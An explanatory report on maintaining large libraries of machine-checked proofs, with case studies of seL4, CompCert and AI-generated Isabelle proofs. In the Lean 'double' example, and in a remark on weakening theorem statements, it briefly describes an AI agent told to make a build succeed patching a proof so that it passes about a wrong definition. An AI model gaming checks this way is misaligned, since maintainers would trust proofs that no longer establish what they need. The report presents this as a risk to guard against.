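# Maintaining Large Libraries of Machine-Checked Proofs, Including Those Written by AI

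## What a machine-checked proof is and how it breaks

A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, and a computer program has verified every step of it. Mathematicians use such proofs for theorems whose proofs are too long or intricate for human referees to check reliably, such as the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture. Software engineers use them to show that a program meets its specification on every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. The best-known verified programs are CompCert, a compiler for the C language, and seL4, the core of an operating system. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs too, some of them millions of lines long.

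A machine-checked proof is also a piece of software, and it can stop working if nobody maintains it. Martens, Tosch and colleagues (2026) found in *Is truth futureproof?* that several proofs from five to ten years ago no longer run as downloaded. The theorems are still true, but the software around the proofs has changed, and somebody has to update the proofs to work with it.

### From script to kernel

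A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer checks. The main ones in this report are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (called Coq until 2025). *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) surveys the engineering of verified software and covers only proof assistants in which a small program, the kernel, checks the final proof, however elaborate the rest of the tool. Everything else depends on the kernel being correct, so its developers try to keep it short enough to read. One group wrote a checker of fewer than 2,700 lines for proofs about machine code.

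Hardly anyone writes in the language that the kernel reads, because it is too detailed. Authors instead write a proof script, a list of commands called tactics. A tactic takes the current goal (the statement still to prove) and either proves it or replaces it with simpler goals, sometimes after a search. In Lean and Rocq, the tactics build a proof term, a complete formal proof that the kernel then checks. In Rocq, for example, a one-line script of half a dozen tactics, including "induction", proves that appending an empty list to any list gives the same list back. The resulting term spells out the induction principle, the base case and the rewriting step in full. Isabelle normally stores no proof term and instead represents a theorem as a value that only the rules of the logic can produce.

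This division of labour makes complex tactics safe to use. A faulty tactic may fail or produce an invalid proof, but the kernel will reject that proof, so bugs in tactics "do not threaten the soundness of Lean as a whole", as the Lean Language Reference says. The Rocq Prover manual gives the same reason for letting users install complex tactics from outside.

A proof script is a set of instructions for producing a proof, and it can break because its result depends on the definitions, lemmas and tactics present when it runs. The script also omits the intermediate goals because, as Martens and colleagues point out, it records only the author's side of the interaction with the machine. When a command fails years later, the maintainer often has to reconstruct the goal it used to act on before working out what went wrong.

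A specification is the formal statement of what a program should do. In mathematics, it is the theorem statement together with the definitions it uses. A proof library is a shared collection of definitions and proved theorems that other proofs can build on. Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean, had 1.9 million lines when *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) described its upkeep, and Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs had 4.8 million. A downstream project is one that depends on a library, and its scripts often cite hundreds of the library's lemmas by name.

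### Four kinds of change

The most familiar cause of breakage is a change to the program or definition that the theorem is about. For example, a programmer might move the body of a function into a helper function. The program still computes the same thing, but unfolding the original function in the proof script now produces the helper's name instead of the body, so the script's next command may have nothing to act on. A proof is brittle if it fails after a change that leaves its theorem true.

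A change to the specification is different, because the old proof may not establish what the new specification requires. For example, a sorting routine might at first be required only to put its output in order, and later also to return the same items it was given. A routine that always returns an empty list meets the first requirement but not the second. Adjusting names or commands in the old proof will not be enough, because somebody has to prove the additional claim.

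Changes to the library affect people who haven't changed their own files. For example, Lean 4.34.0 renamed the lemma `Nat.div_eq` to `Nat.div_eq_ite`. The old name still works for now as a deprecated alias, which triggers a warning that gives the replacement. But according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the lemma was renamed to free the old name for a different lemma, so a script that nobody updates may eventually cite the wrong one. Library authors also generalise lemmas, for instance from the natural numbers to a class of number systems, and the general version may need its arguments in another form. Baanen and colleagues call such changes "exceedingly common" in Mathlib, though most of the resulting adjustments are simple renamings.

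Even adding a lemma to a library can break a proof. Baanen and colleagues distinguish flexible tactics, which work on many goals and leave varied results, from rigid ones, which perform one specific operation. In Lean, the flexible tactic `simp` simplifies a goal using every lemma the library has marked for simplification, while the rigid tactic `rw` replaces one expression with another. If a script runs `simp` and then `rw`, and the library later marks another lemma for simplification, `simp` may go a step further and remove the expression that `rw` was meant to replace, causing `rw` to fail.

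Finally, changes to the proof tool itself can break proofs. Since version 4.33.0, Lean unfolds fewer definitions by default when it compares certain types. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes the symptom, which is that `simp` or another tactic stops applying a lemma it used to apply. Even an improvement can break a proof. Rocq replaced its arithmetic tactic `omega` with a better one called `lia`, and the Rocq Prover documentation warns that the switch can break scripts that rely on `omega` failing. Such a script tries `omega` on several goals at once, then handles the ones left over. If `lia` proves one more goal than `omega` did, the commands that follow run on the wrong goals. In tools such as Dafny, which hand the proof to an automatic solver, even a change with no logical bearing on the theorem can break the proof.

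A project can avoid most of this by never upgrading. A Lean project has a small file that names the exact version it needs, and the old proof still passes with that version installed. But the project then cannot use newer results from the library, and if it falls too far behind, its authors may be unable to contribute their own results back. It also keeps any mistakes in the old version's kernel. Lean 4.34.0 removed three ways to prove "False", a statement from which everything else follows. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found them with the company's internal models. All three needed deliberately constructed input, so they put ordinary developments at little risk, but they matter to anyone checking a proof from a source they do not trust. After such a fix, a newer kernel may correctly reject a proof that an older one accepted.

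### A small example

The following Lean file defines a function `double` on the natural numbers and gives two proofs that its result leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. The symbol `%` stands for the remainder.

```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

-- Proof A
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : double n % 2 = 0 := by
  unfold double
  omega

-- Proof B
theorem double_even' (n : Nat) : double n % 2 = 0 := by
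  unfold double
  rw [← Nat.two_mul]
  exact Nat.mul_mod_right 2 n
```

Both proofs begin with `unfold`, which replaces a name with its definition, so the goal becomes `(n + n) % 2 = 0`. Proof A then calls Lean's `omega`, which finishes the proof without further instruction. Lean's documentation describes `omega` as a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers and natural numbers. It is a separate program from the Rocq tactic of the same name.

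Proof B applies lemmas by hand. The library lemma `Nat.two_mul` states that `2 * n = n + n`. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Reference*, the left arrow makes `rw` apply an equation in reverse, so here it turns `n + n` into `2 * n` and the goal into `2 * n % 2 = 0`. This goal is an instance of the lemma `Nat.mul_mod_right`, which states that a product leaves no remainder when divided by its first factor.

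If a programmer now redefines `double n` as `2 * n`, the function returns the same numbers as before, so the theorem is still true. Proof A still passes, because `omega` handles both `n + n` and `2 * n`. Proof B fails at the `rw` line, because the unfolded goal contains no sum to rewrite. Deleting that line repairs the proof, since the unfolded goal is already the one that the last line proves.

Next, suppose someone mistakenly redefines `double n` as `0`. Proof A passes again because unfolding gives `0 % 2 = 0`, which is true.

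| Definition of `double n` | Proof A | Proof B | Does it double? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n + n` | passes | passes | yes |
| `2 * n` | passes | fails at `rw` | yes |
| `0` | passes | fails at `rw` | no |

Proof B fails in the same way on the harmless change as on the mistaken one, so a maintainer can learn from the failure only that something changed. In both cases, the quickest way to get the file passing again is to replace the last two lines of Proof B with `omega`. A maintainer in a hurry, or an AI agent told to make the build succeed, would do that, and after the mistaken change the file would then contain two valid proofs about a wrong definition.

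Lean gives a hint of this mistake. The release notes for version 4.33.0 show a function of the same shape, which returns 0 whatever its argument, and Lean warns that the variable `n` is unused. The file still compiles, though, and Lean would not have warned if the mistake had been `4 * n`.

### A proof that passes and a statement that means the right thing

Proof A is easy to maintain, but whether it deserves trust depends on whether its statement still means what the reader thinks it means. The line `double n % 2 = 0` is identical in all three versions of the file. If `double` is a program, the specification was too weak from the start, because many functions return even numbers without doubling anything. If `double` is a mathematical definition, the theorem's meaning has changed, and it now means that 0 is even. In either case, rereading the theorem line would not reveal the problem.

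Trusting a machine-checked proof involves a formal question, whether the proof follows from the rules of the system, and an informal one, whether it means what people claim it means. A computer can settle the formal question. Ringer and colleagues trace this distinction to a 1998 paper by Robert Pollack. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes the same distinction between "does the theorem have a valid proof" and "what does the theorem statement mean", and nearly all of its advice concerns validity.

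That advice is a series of increasingly strict checks. In the editor, a double blue tick beside a theorem means that the kernel has accepted its proof. The tick appears even if a lemma it depends on has only a `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, so the next check is a command that lists every axiom the theorem depends on, which reveals any such gap. A tool called lean4checker then runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, in case a tactic has added a theorem without the kernel checking it. When the stakes are highest, a tool called comparator builds the proof in a sealed-off environment and does statement matching, which checks that the theorem proved is the same as the one in a separate, trusted file. For these purposes, the Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code, meaning code that may exploit bugs or mislead its user.

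None of these checks would reject `double n := 0` if that definition were in the trusted file. The guide lists human error in the trusted statement among the risks that remain after comparator has run.

People can test what a formal statement means in much the same way they test software. For a program that decides whether a string matches a pattern, Ringer and colleagues suggest checking the formal definition of "matches" by proving that it holds for a few strings that should match and fails for a few that should not. They also connect the program to an independent formal theory of such patterns, so that an error would have to occur in both places to go unnoticed. For `double`, a line asserting that `double 3 = 6` would pass for `n + n` and `2 * n` and fail for `0` and `4 * n`. A theorem that `double n = 2 * n` for every `n` would be better still. These tests only help if someone thinks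 of them and leaves them alone when they fail.

### Measuring maintenance

The most common measure of a verified program is lines of proof per line of code. The first version of CompCert had about 35,000 lines of Rocq (then called Coq). The compiler's working code made up 13% of these, and specifications and proofs made up the other 87%, or nearly seven lines for each line of code. This ratio measures the size of the proof at one moment, but not how much of it a typical change will disturb.

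Person-years measure effort more directly. The first correctness proofs for seL4 took around 20. Studies of that project, summarised by Ringer and colleagues, found that effort grew in proportion to the length of the proof, and that proof length grew with the square of the size of the statement being proved. If both relations hold elsewhere, a statement twice as large takes about four times the work to prove. Person-years spent on the first proof don't include the years of maintenance that follow, or the cost of computing when an AI writes the proof.

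For brittleness the natural measure is the share of proofs that survive a change. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, define a proof survival rate for each program *i*, where refactoring means rewriting the code without changing what it does:

$$\mathrm{PSR}_i = \frac{\text{number of refactored versions on which the unchanged proof passes}}{\text{number of refactored versions}}$$

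A refactored version counts only if Lean has proved that it returns the same result as the original on every input, so changing `n + n` to `2 * n` would qualify but changing it to `0` would not. Without this rule, Proof A's success on the wrong definition would raise its score. The rate does not measure how much work it takes to repair a failure. Mandiga and Li could apply a simple edit to 139 failures, and adding a single name to one command repaired 109 of them.

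The work of repairing a broken proof can be measured in edited lines, hours or money. None of these measures shows whether the repaired proof still proves the original theorem, and weakening a theorem's statement is often the easiest way to make its proof pass.

Build time is how long the computer takes to recheck everything. For large projects that ranges from tens of minutes to several days, and every maintainer who changes a central file has to wait for at least part of it. Mathlib's maintainers mostly count processor instructions instead of seconds, because the time for the same build varies between runs, even on the same machine. Build time doesn't measure brittleness, because a proof that checks in a few milliseconds can still fail when a lemma it uses is renamed.

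## How seL4 keeps a million lines of proof current

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost program of an operating system cut down to about 10,000 lines of C. It runs with full control of the hardware. A kernel can stop an ordinary program that misbehaves, but nothing protects the machine from a fault in the kernel itself, which is why a team based in Sydney set out to prove this one correct. They finished the proof in Isabelle in July 2009 and have updated it ever since as the kernel changed. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, call it the only proof of its size that anyone has kept current while the requirements, design and code all evolved. They also published what many of the changes cost.

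### From specification to machine code

The team describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification covers the behavior visible to a program that calls the kernel, including what happens on an error. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. To produce it, the kernel's developers built a prototype in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated the prototype into Isabelle. The lowest level is the C code, which the developers wrote by hand to make it fast.

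A refinement proof links each level to the one above it by showing that the upper level permits everything the lower level can do. If each name stands for a set of possible behaviours, the whole chain is

$$\text{machine code} \subseteq \text{C code} \subseteq \text{executable specification} \subseteq \text{abstract specification}$$

The link from the C to the machine code came some years after the others. Automatic tools check that the compiled kernel matches the C, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The proofs still assume that the hardware behaves as modelled and that the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly are correct.

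The team then proved security theorems about the abstract specification. One of them, integrity, is that no program can change data without permission. The C code does only what the specification allows, so the theorem also holds for the C code without a second proof.

The security theorems also help with the informal question of whether the specification describes the intended behaviour. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) points out that a refinement proof doesn't show this. It also reports that the specification of a kernel call grows in proportion to the code behind it, so for a large program, reading the specification is a weak check. Integrity is a much shorter statement, and a specification that accidentally let one program overwrite another's memory would violate it.

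### Why one change disturbs several layers

How much of the proof a change affects depends on where the change starts. Recoding the same algorithm to run faster mainly affects the proof connecting the C code to the executable specification. The team saw this when they added the fastpath, hand-optimised code that handles the most common messages between programs.

Adding a new kind of object means changing more of the proofs. Programs on seL4 do almost everything through capabilities, which are tokens that identify an object in the kernel and carry rights to it. In July 2025 the developers were adding a capability for sending a type of interrupt on ARM processors. seL4's proof repository has edits for it, all dated 7 July, in the access-control proofs, the information-flow proofs and the proofs about how a system distributes its capabilities.

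Changes involving invariants, statements that must hold before and after every kernel call, disrupt the proofs most widely. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report about 80 invariants in *seL4*. One might be that every backward link in the scheduler's queue points to the right entry. The C code relies on invariants to skip checks. For example, the idle thread, which runs when there is nothing else to do, can never be waiting for a device, so the code that handles it doesn't test for that.

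An invariant about the queue has to hold for the whole kernel, including code that has nothing to do with scheduling, because a stray write to memory anywhere could damage the queue. A simplified count shows why this gets expensive. With $n$ operations and $m$ invariants there are $nm$ facts to prove, one for each pair. A feature that brings $k$ new operations and $j$ new invariants adds

$$km + jn + jk$$

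If a kernel had 100 operations and 80 invariants, a feature with one new operation and no new invariant would add 80 facts to prove. A feature that also needed one new invariant would add 181. Most of these facts are easy to prove, but a person or a tool has to prove each one. In the first refinement proof, between the two specifications, invariants took 80% of the effort, and showing that the specifications correspond took the other 20%.

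Microkernels are a hard case for verification because their designers remove everything that could run outside the kernel, and the code that remains is tightly interconnected. In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein notes that microkernels typically lack modularity and strong internal abstractions, and he expects application code to be better suited to verification.

### Growth since 2009

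According to *Proof Statistics*, a page by seL4's research group, Trustworthy Systems, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. The proof covered 7,500 of them and took 200,000 lines of Isabelle. By 2015 the proof files had reached about 500,000 lines, and a 2021 talk by two of the project's leaders put the figure at one million. The kernel barely grew and still had about 10,000 lines of C when the proof passed 600,000, so the ratio of proof to code rose from roughly 23 to 1 to somewhere near 100 to 1. Most of the new proof establishes additional theorems or covers additional processors.

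Klein and colleagues reported in 2014 that designing and coding the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5. About nine of the 20.5 went into general tools and libraries, and the team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years. Klein explains that another commonly cited figure, 25 person-years, includes exploratory work and models that the team later dropped.

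Later theorems took less work than the first because they could build on it. Integrity took 7.4 person-months. Confidentiality, which means that a program cannot obtain information it is not authorized to have, took 40.7 person-months, and linking the C to the machine code took about two person-years. Most of this work went into proving new things. Figures for the work of keeping existing proofs current are harder to find, but the 2014 paper gives them for several individual changes.

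### What individual changes cost

| Change | Extent | Proof effort |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about a day's programming | 2–3 days |
| New system call that runs a short sequence of existing ones | one day to design and code | under a quarter of a person-month |
| Message fastpath | an optimised route beside the existing one | 5 person-months |
| Scheduler redesign | small edits at almost every point of contact with the scheduler | 9 person-months |
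| Reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year, 17% of the original proof effort |
| Deterministic abstract specification | the specification, with almost no change to the C | 18.5 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell code modified, another 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years, 32% of the effort to date |

For local changes, Klein and colleagues found the effort "always low and roughly proportional to the size of the change". For other changes, the amount of code predicts effort poorly. Work on interrupts and page tables changed or added code equal to 49% of the prototype and took 32% of the earlier proof effort. Work on reply capabilities changed less than 5% of the code but took 17% of the proof effort. The percentages have slightly different bases, but reply capabilities took at least five times as much effort for each percent of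 code.

A reply capability lets a program that has received a message answer it. The kernel creates one on the fly in the receiver and deletes it after a single use. Before reply capabilities were added, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many proofs relied on those conditions. The team now had to prove that the conditions held along many new paths through the code. Some didn't, so the team had to write special-case proofs or change existing invariants, and each changed invariant had to be proved again for the whole kernel. Interrupts and page tables were a much bigger addition but required only minor adjustments to existing invariants. Most of the work on them came from new invariants.

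The scheduler redesign is simple to describe but affects the whole kernel. The original kernel sometimes left a waiting thread in the queue of threads ready to run, on the assumption that it would soon be ready again. This saved time on average, but in the worst case the scheduler had to remove every waiting thread in the system before it found one to run. The new design keeps only runnable threads in the queue. This rule is a new kernel-wide invariant and accounts for part of the nine person-months.

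The team made the abstract specification deterministic with almost no change to the program. The original specification left some choices open, such as which thread runs next, so an implementation could make them depend on a secret and still satisfy the specification. A proof that the specification preserved confidentiality would then not carry over to the C code. The team removed the open choices that programs could observe and updated the existing correctness proofs to match. This took 18.5 person-months, nearly as much work as the 20.4 person-months spent on the confidentiality proofs.

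The effort of maintaining proofs also led the team to put off some improvements. The verified fastpath needed 227 processor cycles to deliver a message, while the best unverified version needed 188. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster code, but the gain was small and tied to particular processors, and they weren't sure it would be worth the effort. In 2014, two improvements to response times were also waiting for proofs. New features often start on an experimental branch, and the developers move them to the main version only after talking to the verification team. As a result, whether the proofs apply to the copy of seL4 on a device depends on the version, the processor and the configuration.

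Verification also saves some maintenance work, because the team no longer has to fix implementation bugs in verified code, which are a frequent reason to change ordinary software. The team found 144 bugs in the C code while proving it correct, after tests and student projects had found 16.

### Attempts to predict the effort

A manager quoting a price needs to estimate the effort before the work begins, so the team looked for a way to do this in seL4's own records. Klein and colleagues summarise the results in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*. Across the project's main proofs and specifications, length alone accounted for 91% of the variation in effort (linear fit, $R^2$ = 0.914). Across 24 individual contributions, the number of lines changed in the repository accounted for 93% ($R^2$ = 0.93). The second comparison is close to a measure of maintenance, but nobody knows how many lines a change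 will alter until it is finished.

The researchers predicted proof length from the theorem statement, which exists before the proof. They compared the number of distinct definitions in each statement with the total number of lines needed to prove it. They studied four parts of the seL4 proofs and two outside projects in the Archive of Formal Proofs, one about Java threads and the other about a program for solving logical formulas. In all six, proof length rose with the square of the number of definitions in the statement.

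The fit is less useful for prediction than it looks. In most cases the relation was much weaker until the researchers adjusted the statement size. People often write a lemma in more detail than its proof needs, so the researchers counted only the definitions that also appear in the proof:

$$s = |D_{\text{statement}} \cap D_{\text{proof}}|$$

With this adjustment, $R^2$ was 0.937 for the invariants of the abstract specification, 0.802 for the logic solver and 0.694 for the Java project. But the adjustment uses the finished proof, which a manager doesn't yet have. Klein and colleagues argue that an experienced proof engineer could strike out the irrelevant definitions in advance. That is plausible, but they had not yet tested it on a new project.

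The curve's coefficients also varied widely between projects, so a curve fitted to one project cannot be used directly for another. A wider study by Blanchette and colleagues, which Klein and colleagues cite, found a good quadratic fit ($R^2$ above 0.7) in only about 50 of roughly 200 entries in the Archive of Formal Proofs. Most of the best-fitting entries were software verification, which supports the relation for projects like seL4 but suggests that it does not hold for proofs in general.

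All of this concerns proofs written for the first time. When a user asked on the seL4 mailing list how much change the proofs could accommodate, Gerwin Klein (2015) replied that predicting how much work re-proof would take was "a bit of a black art". He wrote that many cases were easy to predict, but a change to something central could invalidate a lot of the proof. The team tried to choose changes that fit how seL4 already worked, and anyone who wanted a verified feature outside their plans had to provide funding. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, he and his colleagues acknowledged that they had done little research on modifying existing proofs, even though the team had by then spent more than twice as long maintaining seL4 as building it.

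They proposed estimating how far a change would spread by counting how many lemmas refer to a function or how many proofs unfold a definition. Such a count would probably have identified capability creation as risky to change. It could not have shown that some of the conditions for reply capabilities were false, which the team learned by trying to prove them.

### Making the proofs more robust

Three leaders of the verification work, Gerwin Klein, June Andronick and Rafal Kolanski, later founded the company Proofcraft. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Engineering*, most of the group's work in this area has moved there. Proofcraft's business depends on changes being affordable, and *Proof Robustness in the seL4® verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) describes how the team tries to keep them affordable.

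One method is to keep proof scripts from depending on details. For example, a script that needs the size of a page table could cite the rule that gives it, but the team prefers the script to cite `bit_sizes`, a named collection of all the rules for kernel object sizes. When somebody changes a size or adds an object, they update the collection, and scripts that use it have a good chance of still working. The team also packages common sequences of proof steps as single commands, so a repair to a command applies to every script that calls it.

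Much of the proof relies on the tactic `wp`, which reasons backwards through a piece of kernel code, from the condition that should hold at the end to the condition needed at the start. At each function call, it looks up a lemma about the called function. If a programmer rewrites a function, the maintainer proves its lemmas again. Proofs about code that calls the function can stay as they are if the lemmas' statements haven't changed.

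Another command, `crunches`, handles the many easy facts that invariants create. Given a function and a property, it tries to prove that the function preserves the property, working through each function that the given function calls. When the code changes, the command runs again on the new version and often succeeds without help. Klein and Kolanski regard automation as the easy option and say that it can replace other techniques, but building it takes expertise, and knowing which changes it should withstand takes foresight.

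Some invariants need no proof if a type enforces them. For example, seL4 gives address spaces numerical identifiers of limited size. If the identifier's type holds only 7 bits, an oversized identifier cannot exist, so no proof has to rule one out. But introducing the type takes work, and 7-bit numbers are awkward to handle in Haskell.

Other invariants can be kept in one place. The team proved almost all of them about the specifications and designed the C proof to reuse them. This is partly why the C proof took three person-years, while the proof at the level above took eight. The security theorems are at a still higher level, so most optimisations of the C code cannot affect them.

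By 2021 the proofs covered three processor architectures. Much of the kernel works the same way on all of them, so the team has been dividing the proof into a general part, which they prove once, and a part specific to each architecture. For the RISC-V architecture they also described the page tables in a more regular, general form, and finished the proof much faster. Only part of the proof had been divided by architecture in 2021, and seL4's repository shows Kolanski still splitting files in July 2025, because each split is a large refactoring of proofs that already work.

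Isabelle, the proof assistant seL4 uses, also changes. The team updated its C parser and other verification tools for Isabelle2025 in June 2025, according to seL4's tools directory. Keeping such tools in separate libraries lets the team maintain them independently, but Klein and Kolanski warn that an upgrade can still break the proofs that use them.

All of these practices depend on finding breakages early. Since before 2014, a server has rerun the proofs after each change to the repository and identified the parts that need repair. Outside contributors can test how a change affects the proofs before anyone accepts it. This matters even for changes to support hardware that the proofs don't cover, because those changes sometimes affect the proofs when they aren't supposed to. The system also records which version of the proofs belongs to which version of the code, so users can check whether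 a theorem applies to their kernel.

Klein and Kolanski cite the project's growth as evidence that the methods work. The growth is good evidence that a skilled team can maintain a million lines of proof. It doesn't show how much each practice contributed, because the talk doesn't count how many proofs survived a change with and without that practice. Klein and Kolanski also name features that are hard to abstract, including support for multicore processors.

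### AI-written proofs for seL4

In 2021 Klein and Kolanski wrote that automatic proof repair was at an early stage and that much remained to do. Since then AI systems have become much better at proving seL4's theorems. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs, each with an explanation. The model is small enough for a company to run on its own computers. Given a theorem and the relevant definitions and lemmas, it writes a complete proof script in one attempt. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems drawn from all ten parts of the seL4 proofs. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems.

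The model also writes an explanation beside each step of its proofs, which could help a maintainer reconstruct the goals that the script leaves out. But Isabelle checks only the script, so the explanation might be wrong.

The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached a higher success rate by searching through possible proof steps. It generates 128 possible next steps with a small language model, runs them in Isabelle and tries to repair the ones that fail. It drops any resulting goal for which it finds a counterexample and continues from the most promising of the rest. If the search ends without a proof, it passes the best remaining goals to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls automatic provers. The system proved 77.6% of about 2,800 theorems, while Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. It proved 69.8% of the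 theorems from parts of seL4 that were absent from its training data.

Most of those theorems have short proofs. The ones the system proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs, and its success rate fell to around 20% on the 393 theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines. He and colleagues also report that the system saved 79.8% of human effort in a simulation where it received the opening lines of the human proof and had to finish it. A one-line proof has the same weight in that figure as a hundred-line proof. The figure is also barely higher than the success rate with no help, because the opening lines made little difference. Even with the first 90% of each proof supplied, the system completed only 86% of them. The 36.2% is more informative for a team deciding how many people it needs.

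In a large sample of the system's failed searches, about 61% of the errors came from steps that cited a lemma, method or constant that did not exist in that context. Libraries often rename lemmas, so a model trained on last year's proofs would presumably make this mistake more often on this year's.

Both teams tested their systems on theorems from a finished proof, where the right statement was already written and the supporting lemmas were in place. Zhang and colleagues mention maintenance as a use, but neither paper's experiments include repairing the proofs after a change to the kernel. Repair after a local optimisation may differ little from these tests, since the statements usually stay the same and only the scripts fail. The difference would be large for reply capabilities, because much of that person-year went into discovering which conditions no longer held and which invariants should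 replace them, and a system that only proves the statements it is given would not have done that.

These results are better read as a lower bound on what AI can do with seL4. Both systems use small models, and He and colleagues suggest that a large one could take over planning long proofs. They tried two leading models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on a single seL4 theorem, and both failed after about a minute of reasoning. This test is too small to judge even those models by, and stronger ones have appeared since.

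A higher success rate would not by itself make the proofs easy to maintain. One theorem in He and colleagues' paper is about the code that handles a memory fault on ARM processors. The human proof is a single compound command. For each function that reads the processor's fault registers, it cites a lemma stating that the function leaves the kernel's state unchanged. The AI system proved the same theorem in 29 steps, using none of those lemmas and instead unfolding the functions' definitions and reasoning about their contents. Isabelle accepts both proofs. If somebody later rewrites one of the functions, a maintainer of the human proof can prove one lemma again and leave the command unchanged. The AI proof could fail at any of several steps, and whoever repairs it will first have to work out what each of those steps was for.

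## How CompCert keeps changes to a verified compiler local

A new invariant in seL4 has to hold for the whole kernel, so a small change to the code can affect proofs in every part of it. A compiler is easier to divide because it translates a program in a series of passes, each using the previous one's output. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues built at the French research institute Inria, has a Rocq proof that is divided by pass in the same way. Companies use CompCert for critical software. According to its news page, the company AbsInt qualified it in March 2026 for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft.

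### What the theorem promises

A compiler bug can turn a correct program into a faulty executable without warning, and then anything proved about the source code may be false of the code that runs. CompCert's theorem excludes such bugs from the passes it covers. It compares the behaviour of the source program with that of the compiled code. A behaviour consists of a program's input and output operations, together with whether it stops, runs for ever or "goes wrong", which means doing something C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. Write $S \Downarrow B$ when program $S$ can run with behaviour $B$. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), states the requirement for a source program $S$ and compiled code $C$:

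$$S \text{ never goes wrong} \;\Longrightarrow\; \forall B\;(C \Downarrow B \Rightarrow S \Downarrow B)$$

The theorem guarantees that the compiled code does only what the source allows. The compiled code may have fewer possible behaviours than the source, since C often lets the compiler choose the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression. The theorem doesn't cover source programs that go wrong. It also doesn't guarantee that compilation will succeed, so a compiler that refused every program would satisfy it.

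Proving this directly is awkward because the proof has to start from the compiled code and work back to the source. Most of CompCert's proofs go from source to compiled code instead, which is enough when the compiled code is deterministic. Deterministic code has only one behaviour for given inputs, so showing that the compiled code can behave as the source does also shows that it can't behave any other way.

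### One simulation per pass

The 2009 version of CompCert had 14 passes and 8 intermediate languages. CompCert (2025) lists 20 passes for version 3.16, each with its own code and proof files. Each language a program is translated through has a formal semantics, a set of rules for how one step of execution changes the program's state.

To prove a pass correct by simulation, its author defines a relation between states of the original program and states of the translated one, then proves that whenever the original takes a step, the translated program can take matching steps, with the same input and output, and end in a related state. If the two programs start in related states, their whole executions match. Some passes delete instructions, so a step of the original may match no step of the translated program. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022) describes a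 measure, chosen separately for each pass, that must decrease whenever this happens, so the original can't keep running forever while the translated program takes no steps.

The passes then join by composition. If the first pass turns $S$ into $I$, the second turns $I$ into $C$, and $\approx$ means that a translation preserves behaviour, then

$$S \approx I \;\text{ and }\; I \approx C \;\Longrightarrow\; S \approx C$$

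Suppose a programmer improves constant propagation, the pass that replaces `2 + 3` with `5`. This pass reads and writes RTL, an intermediate language that resembles machine code but has an unlimited supply of registers. The programmer has to prove again that the pass preserves the behaviour of every RTL program. The later passes need no new proof, because their theorems cover every RTL program, including any that the old version would never have produced. The earlier passes don't refer to constant propagation. The final theorem depends only on the statements of the individual passes' theorems, which haven't changed.

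Adding a pass can be an equally local change. Seven of the 20 passes translate RTL into RTL, so a developer can insert an eighth by proving one theorem and adding one link to the chain.

For this to work, a pass may rely only on what the definition of its input language guarantees. If register allocation never uses certain registers and a later pass depends on that, the definition of the language between them must include the restriction. This helps explain why CompCert has so many languages. Leroy writes that many are small variations on one another, and that separate languages were more convenient for verification than subsets of a few general ones.

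### Changes that spread

A language definition is part of the theorem for every pass that reads or writes the language. In CompCert 3.16, one pass generates RTL, seven transform it, and register allocation takes it as input, so a change to RTL's semantics changes the meaning of the theorems for nine of the 20 passes. The simulation proofs also go through the language's instructions case by case, so a new instruction adds a case to each proof.

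*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes a change of this sort that developers avoided. The KVX processor has hardware loops, in which the processor jumps back when it reaches an end point stored in a special register. In all of CompCert's assembly languages, an instruction that isn't a branch continues to the next one. Modelling hardware loops would mean changing the semantics of every instruction and proving new invariants about the loop registers. The developers of the KVX version left such loops to unverified code that runs after the proved passes.

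Even more of CompCert depends on the memory model, which treats memory as a set of separate blocks and a pointer as a block with an offset inside it. The languages' semantics use the model to define loads and stores, and the simulation proofs use it to relate memory before and after a pass. In *Formal Verification of a C-like Memory Model*, Leroy and Blazy (2008) used the model's properties to prove three passes correct. Code shared by all languages and passes, including the memory model and machine arithmetic, made up 10,000 of the 42,000 lines that Leroy counted in 2009.

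CompCert 1.7, released in March 2010, introduced a refined memory model. CompCert's release history doesn't include hours or line counts for adapting the proofs, and no such figure appears to have been published elsewhere. Besson and Blazy later developed a different model that can represent unfinished computations on pointers. They had to adapt the proofs of the front-end passes, even though they had designed the model to fit CompCert's existing proof framework.

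Some known flaws would require another such revision. Monniaux and Boulmé described one in 2022 that affects bit fields, which are parts of a machine word that a C program can set separately. If a program sets one bit field in an uninitialised word, the model treats the whole word as undefined, including the bits just written. Fixing this would require a memory model that tracks individual bits.

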